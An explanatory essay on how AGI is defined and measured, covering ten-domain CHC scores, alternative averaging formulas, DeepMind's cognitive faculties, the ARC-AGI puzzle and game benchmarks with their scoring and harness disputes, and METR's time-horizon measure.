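Adding up scores from ten domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero in memory storage and still be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

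Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalizes uneven profiles. It uses the generalized mean:

**Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)**

- s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, from 0 to 100.
- n is the number of domains.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Lower values allow less of this.

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to low scores. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile.

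Suppose a system scores 80 in nine domains, and only the tenth varies:

| Tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 73 | 65 | 47 |
| 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

A score of zero in one domain lowers the arithmetic mean by only eight points but reduces the geometric mean to zero, because the geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the scores together.

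Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. This gives about 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He used a total of 58% for GPT-5, from an earlier version of the definition paper, but the difference from the later total is too small to matter here.

Fourati is right that the ordinary average overstates the ability of a system with a severe weakness, but his replacement depends heavily on how it treats a zero. His formula replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and his published results match a floor of one millionth of full marks. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. With the domain scores in the table above, raising the floor to 1% of full marks would increase the geometric mean to about 39% and his combined measure by 12 points, to about 36%. That increase is hard to justify, because a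 grader could hardly tell memory at one millionth of full marks from memory at 1%.

The geometric mean also depends on how finely the tests divide each ability. When Fourati applies it within domains, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero because the model fails the small tests of rhythm, music and speech sounds. Many people have no sense of pitch, and a deaf person might score zero for the whole auditory domain, but nobody would conclude that these people lack general intelligence.

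He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on one difficult reasoning benchmark, and that 7% is close to GPT-4's on another. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total. Their framework draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

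- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses, or directly from text
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
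- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed isn't one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it.

To test a system, researchers first give it a wide range of private tasks that isolate each faculty as far as possible, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The researchers then give the same tasks to the sample of adults described earlier. Finally, they build a profile that ranks the system against those adults on each faculty.

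According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations. Most people would not meet that second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten (0.5¹⁰), though the true share is higher because human abilities tend to go together.

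The framework included profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real system. Burnell and colleagues said existing benchmarks had large gaps, especially in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, then held a contest for new benchmarks on those four faculties and on executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes a winning entry on executive functions. A set of contest entries still falls far short of a complete profile with a human baseline.

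In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 everyday questions that tests reliability and doesn't cover the ten faculties. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This gap matters for cognitive profiles too, because a system can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticizes the scheme behind the 57% score for testing each system only once.

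### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test score is useful if we can infer more from it than performance on that test. Psychologists infer that a person who can repeat a long list of digits has a good working memory, because people who do well on that test tend to do well on similar ones. They found this pattern by testing people, and it may not hold for an AI. For example, GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sounds or images.

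In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who use AI, describes two ways to measure a construct badly. The test can leave out part of the construct, or the score can depend on something else. GPT-5's speed score seems to have the second problem. Several speed tests require the model to process images or sound, so a weakness at either can lower its speed score as well as its vision or hearing score.

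Another check is whether scores predict performance outside the test, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats as part of the evidence that a benchmark is valid. There is little such evidence for scores on human cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, but the best system on the Remote Labor Index that year completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, so this gap doesn't refute it, but 57% shouldn't be read as the share of a person's work that GPT-5 could do. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to show how each of their faculties relates to real-world performance.

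One possible reply is that the tests don't need to reveal a humanlike mind. If an educated adult can remember a shopping list or plan a trip, it is reasonable to ask whether a machine can too, however it does so. CHC theory is a good source of topics for such tests because the people who developed it thought carefully about the range of human ability. This reply justifies using the topics as a checklist of tasks, but it doesn't show that a system with a high score has the same underlying abilities as a person.

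*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing a task when prompted is enough to pass. For example, a person may apply yesterday's correction to today's report without a reminder, while a model may do so only when told to check its notes.

### Can notes and search replace memory?

Long contexts and web search can hide an AI system's poor memory. A developer might put a company's entire codebase into a model's context, or let the model search for facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and won't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Search finds facts but doesn't give a model a memory of its own that grows with experience.

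Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so, and they would test it with its built-in tools. A model that kept excellent notes could therefore do well on their memory tests, while under the other scheme the notes might count as a way of hiding a score of zero for memory.

They also see a problem with tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. They propose giving people in the baseline the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures searching rather than memory.

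The diary, if it works, is probably good enough for someone choosing an assistant, but it may not be enough to show that a machine can learn as a person does. If an editor received hundreds of corrections over several months, notes could record that a client dislikes semicolons, but a human editor would also develop better judgment about sentences that no note covers. A fair test would run for months and use new material at the end.

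The workaround has improved, at least for shorter periods. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd estimates that the best models can hold the equivalent of about a week of experience in context, but he lists learning over longer periods among their weaknesses.

### How much should each ability count?

Equal weights are simple, but CHC theory doesn't require them. Reynolds objects that they treat speed and the ability to retain new information as equally important, so a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues had already explained that they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other choices could be reasonable.

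Even the list of domains affects the weights. The CHC list in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI score counts them separately. Merging them and giving the resulting nine domains equal weight would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. If the three memory domains instead counted for 20% each, with the other seven sharing the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

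GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The models' total scores, and therefore GPT-5's distance from AGI, depend much more on the weights.

Including physical abilities would make the largest change. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than the quality of a system's sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50% on that measure.

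Google DeepMind's taxonomy falls between the two. It counts control of a body or robot as part of generation but leaves out the details of touch, smell and temperature, although Burnell and colleagues say these could be very useful for cooking. Leaving out physical skill is reasonable if AGI means human-level thinking, but harder to defend if it means being able to do what people do, including making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

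### Does 57% mean more than halfway?

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 95% around September 2028, though the score may not be a reliable way to predict a date.

But the points aren't equally hard to get. GPT-5 had 43 points left to gain, and 23 of them were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where the score hadn't improved since GPT-4. The earlier gains are therefore little help in predicting how long those 23 points will take. They could come quickly if one new method fixes memory, or very slowly if nobody finds one.

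The disagreement about timing is mostly about memory. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe AI as halfway to AGI and expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives AI a 50% chance of scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *Continual Learning*, by chrhenning, argues that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive because there has been effectively no progress on long-term storage.

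A system with full marks everywhere else would still need at least five of the ten points for memory storage to reach 95%. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so Khoja's forecast depends on researchers raising that score to at least five.

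## What do the ARC-AGI puzzles measure, and what does a perfect score show?

The ARC-AGI puzzles measure how well a system works out the rules of something it has never seen before. In the third and latest version, the system has to learn games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on these games in September 2026, or 62.7% when the harness didn't preserve its private reasoning between moves. The higher score shows that it can learn small, self-contained games in fewer moves than people typically need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says this isn't enough to call Astra AGI.

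### Intelligence as efficient learning

Most definitions of AGI ask what a system can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) asked how much it needed in order to learn to do it. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the generalization difficulty (how far the new situations differ from the practice). Without its weights and skill levels, his formula is roughly:

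**intelligence ≈ the average, over many tasks, of generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a card game with a difficulty of 1, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The first needs 4 units of practice, so it scores 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, while the second needs 99 and scores 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. A test of skill would rank them equally, but Chollet's measure rates the first 20 times higher. The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure these quantities, so nobody can calculate it exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's Υ.

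Chollet wanted to control for priors and experience because developers can use either to "buy" skill. In the extreme case, a program could store millions of game positions with a good move for each and play by looking up the closest match. With enough positions it would play well, but they wouldn't help it play any other game. Deep Blue's programmers gave it skill by using their own knowledge of chess, while the company that pays an operator to steer a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee all day is using practice.

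Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it. Chollet argued that people wrongly make the same inference about machines.

For the same reason, ARC Prize rejects definitions of AGI based on automating most economically valuable work. It calls such automation a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

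*PotARCin* (2026) explains that in the puzzles, "acquiring a skill" from experience means inferring a puzzle's rule from a handful of examples. It doesn't include learning over weeks or months. A system could therefore get full marks on the puzzles and still score zero for long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's score for that ability on the ten-ability scale.

### The colored grids of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

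Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, usually about three. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts. In one of Chollet's examples, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and the solver has to continue the line in a new grid.

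Every puzzle has a different rule, to prevent memorization. The puzzles require only knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what it means for one thing to be inside another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles used for official scoring got 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

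The best entry in a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs improved on most other benchmarks as developers trained them on more text, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores rose little. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

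In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits o3 and its predecessor, o1, with the first signs of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) in LLM-based systems. By November 2026 the best models scored 98.5%, so the benchmark was saturated.

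ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It used the same kind of grid but required several steps of reasoning. A puzzle in this style might include a green shape with one hole and a blue shape with two. The solver would have to work out from the examples that these shapes are a key, then count the holes in larger shapes and recolor them to match. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Over 400 untrained people tested the puzzles, and at least two solved each one.

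Scores on the second version rose faster. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A special harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost from $0.81 to about $30 per puzzle. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, Fields Model, scored 91.25% with an open-source system that runs offline.

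The Tiny Recursive Model is good evidence that a system can do fairly well on these puzzles without much general ability. The network has only 7 million weights, too few for it to hold a conversation or write a useful program, but it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

The large models may also have had more practice than the test's designers intended. ARC-AGI files store colors as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although its instructions didn't mention the benchmark or explain the numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that puzzles like these were well represented in its training data.

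Keeping the official puzzles private doesn't fully solve this problem. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. The model would then need less reasoning to solve the private puzzles because it had practiced on many like them. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has helped recent models, but they can't tell how much, or whether developers did it deliberately. If they are right, practice has raised models' scores on a test that Chollet designed to prevent this.

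### ARC-AGI-3 and its games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and apply what it learned to later, harder levels.

In the game cd82, for example, the player has to recreate a picture shown in the top left corner by turning a container of paint the right way and then dipping it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed. The model had identified the key that rotates the container by its fourth move and had seen another key apply paint by its sixth, but it never connected these facts with the picture, and it scored zero.

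Opus 4.7 could also win a level without working out its rules. It finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves using a wrong theory, that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus 4.7 never got past it. This is a good reason to test several levels of each game instead of counting one win as learning.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people usually tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first try.

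The claim that "humans score 100%" therefore means at least two people could finish each game, not that an average person could finish them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, and people finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games used for official scores are harder.

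### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number people needed. ARC Prize calculates it in four steps:

1. **Baseline.** For each level, it takes the median number of moves among the first-time players who completed it. With an even number of players, it uses the slower of the middle two.
2. **Level score.** It divides the human baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result. An AI that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than full marks, up to 115%.
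3. **Game score.** It averages the levels, giving later ones more weight. A cap stops fast play on early levels from making up for levels the AI never finished.
4. **Total.** It averages the scores for all the games.

If people need 10 moves for a level, an AI that also takes 10 gets 100%. One that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its game score is

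(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15 = 47%.

A total of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished half the games. It could have finished all of them rather slowly.

The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. If only the best two of ten players finish a hard level, the AI is compared with the slower of those two rather than the median of all ten. Matching the baseline is therefore harder than matching an ordinary person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

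In another way, the scoring favors AI, because it counts only moves. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The scoring also doesn't account for the model's practice in training, although experience is part of Chollet's definition. ARC Prize tries to limit the value of that practice by keeping most of the games private and making them different from the public ones.

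### Astra's two scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, none of the four leading models it tested scored above 0.5%. By July 2026, official scores had reached 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's results followed in September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The standard harness uses the same minimal setup for every model and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the context-management features that a model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize ran Astra in both on the 55 games it uses to test commercial models, and varied the amount of reasoning (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

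| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

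With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. These figures come from the 98.6% run, not the 99.9% run. ARC Prize admits it had expected that an AI might finish the games but would need much more exploration than people.

Astra's notes help explain how it did so well. It recorded the state of a game in shorthand that it invented as it played. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to the colored parts of a mechanism. Opus 4.7 had noticed what individual keys did in the game cd82 but couldn't turn this into a plan.

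Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it cost around ten times as much. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, which works out to roughly $35 per completed game at the public games' success rate.

### What the adapter changes

OpenAI had argued for different settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes about them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

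OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

This seems a fair complaint, because people remember why they made their last move. The human testers would probably have done much worse if ARC Prize had wiped their memories after every turn and left them only their notes.

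With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more than in its best standard run. There was presumably little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of this gain may have come from keeping a better record of the game.

In April, ARC Prize had opposed the use of harnesses in official scores because a developer could build its own knowledge of the games into a harness. It had seen a harness from researchers at Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, so the harness helped with some games but not with new games in general.

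Chollet responded to OpenAI by rejecting any harness made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that models might then run under different conditions, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model can do with the tools its developer built for it, which matters more to a customer. Testing with the adapter also seems closer to the human test, although ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

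### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is the wrong comparison

After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error, which TNW had made in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% for a model released about two months later.

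TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With similar help from OpenAI, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. The adapter alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%, so Astra must also be much better at these games than Sol.

Purpose-built harnesses can get higher scores with weaker models, at least on games their designers can study. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reran low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better result. Their 99% score is evidence that this method solves the games well, but it doesn't show that either model would think of the method unaided.

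### The leaderboard in November 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model without stating the harness. The last column below gives the harness only where ARC Prize or press coverage identifies it.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | Provider adapter |
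| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | Nov 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13 | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sep 29 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sep 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% | Not stated |
| Grok 4.7 | Sep 21 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% | Not stated |
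| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider adapter (62.7% with standard) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small almost matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the two sets of grid puzzles but scores 70 points lower on the games. Some of that gap could be due to the harness, but the gap still suggests that skill at inferring a rule from examples isn't enough to learn a game by exploring it.

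The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% to 100% in eight months, while the first version of ARC-AGI stayed difficult for AI models for five years, until o3. The test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another when they run with their developers' settings. Scores from the standard harness might still distinguish them, if ARC Prize publishes those scores for every model.

Purpose-built systems are also improving. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 in the 2026 competition, scoring 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. That is higher than Astra's standard score, although the competition uses a different set of private games. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a system can do anything besides play such games.

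### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

OpenAI presented Astra's score as the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called the score a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

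This limitation matters because a new job can involve an unclear goal, colleagues who change their minds and mistakes that cause trouble months later. None of this can happen in a puzzle game that most people finish or abandon within 20 minutes. Before Astra's result, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly warned that the benchmark might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

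Still, it is easy to see why someone might accuse ARC Prize of redefining the test each time models beat it. ARC Prize built a second version after models beat the first, and had released a third by the time they nearly beat the second. Models have now beaten the third, and ARC Prize is considering what should come next.

ARC Prize replies that it never offered a perfect score as proof of AGI, and says it made this clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3. The paper describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize already planned yearly versions up to a fifth when every leading model still scored below 1%. The plan for further tests was therefore not a reaction to Astra meeting the old requirement.

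The logic of the reply is also sound. If ordinary people can learn a simple game and an AI can't, the AI isn't yet as general as people are. If the AI can learn it, that objection disappears, but others may remain, so success doesn't show that the AI is as general as people.

Chollet was less cautious in 2019 than ARC Prize is now. He predicted that if a program could solve the first version at a human level, anyone could teach it a wide range of tasks with a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. Models now match the two human testers on that version. Either they are closer to what he described than ARC Prize has acknowledged, or the puzzles were a weaker sign of general ability than he expected. The evidence about training data supports the second explanation, and Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown what the scores would predict.

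ARC Prize also introduced its human results for ARC-AGI-3 with "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since outperformed the human baseline in that dataset, so anyone who still thinks Astra isn't AGI needs other evidence.

A series of tests that can always be extended also needs a stopping point, or no system could ever pass it. In announcing o3's result in December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. That standard hasn't been met. On Google DeepMind's everyday questions, for example, the best models still make mistakes when they have to be right consistently.

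The next version may not follow that rule. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself, and open-ended innovation. Both would be useful to measure, but neither is easy for regular people. ARC Prize could pay members of the public $115 to learn puzzle games, but very few of them could make an original scientific discovery in 90 minutes. It would need to compare AI with a much more unusual group of people, and an AI that can learn everything an ordinary adult can could still fail the new test.

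## Why is it hard to fix a threshold?

Anyone who sets a threshold for AGI has to make at least seven choices, and reasonable people disagree about each one. Some of these choices greatly change the result. For example, GPT-5 scored over two hours on one well-known measure if it had to succeed half the time, but only 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI and Microsoft once made part of their contract depend on AGI, but in April 2026 they replaced that condition with fixed dates.

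### Which people?

The definitions above compare AI with typical adults, skilled workers or Nobel Prize winners. Even "skilled worker" is imprecise, because people work faster on projects they know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays people to do the same software tasks as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they have little or no background on the project, so METR likens them to new hires. An AI could outperform a new hire but not an equally skilled colleague who has worked on the same code for a year.

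People with similar training also differ a lot in speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower a model's rating by a factor of 2.3. A model rated at two hours could then come out at 52 minutes or at more than four and a half hours.

### Which tasks, and how many?

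People and AI models find different tasks hard, so the choice of tasks can decide which of them scores higher. In one of the everyday questions in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, for example, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on the exam's image questions (84% correct) and worst on those involving mathematics or following rules (76%). The models did the reverse, with 83% on images and 98% on mathematics and rules. People and models didn't answer identical sets of questions, so we can compare which kinds each found harder, but not their scores. Still, an examiner could favor either side by adding more of one kind of question.

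A model's rating can depend heavily on which tasks are in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when its test grew from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's rating rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of them, models designed tests for other AI models, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold based only on code would miss both weaknesses.

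Requiring a set number of tasks is also difficult, because there is no agreed way to count them. Cooking could be one task or five hundred. Counting also favors what a system can already do over what it could learn. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the ability to do many specified tasks and the ability to be trained for any task. People are much more general in the second sense. Hardly anyone can fly a plane, remove an appendix and speak Finnish, but many people could learn any one of them.

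### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

The earlier scores of 57% and 24% for GPT-5 came from two ways of averaging nearly the same results. The choice can also change which of two models looks better. On a strict measure of consistency in Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 68.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%. Both did worst on vision, where Sonnet led by 55.7% to 47.9%. Hydrogen is therefore ahead if strengths can make up for weaknesses, and Sonnet is ahead if the weakest category decides. (Both gaps are small enough to be chance.)

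Whether an average score is a fair summary of a system's abilities depends on how people will use the system. If its tasks are separate, the average is fair, because an employer can give the tasks it does badly to somebody else. But if one job requires every ability in turn, as making coffee in an unfamiliar house does, the weakest ability can ruin the whole job.

### How reliable must it be?

Benchmarks usually report a model's success rate, but they don't establish what rate is high enough, which depends on the task. A success rate of 50% may be fine for a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures, but it would be disastrous for someone paying invoices.

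METR's time horizon makes this choice explicit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as a way to describe AI ability in human terms. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model should complete half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. **Time the people.** It usually averages the times of everyone who finished the task, and otherwise relies on an estimate.
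2. **Test the model.** It runs the model on each task six times.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR then finds the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80%.

The curve has this form:

**p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)ᵇ**

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
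- b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, both sides are 1 and p is 50%. tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that b is about 0.81, which makes it possible to extend the curve to stricter requirements:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Source of the figure |
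|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |

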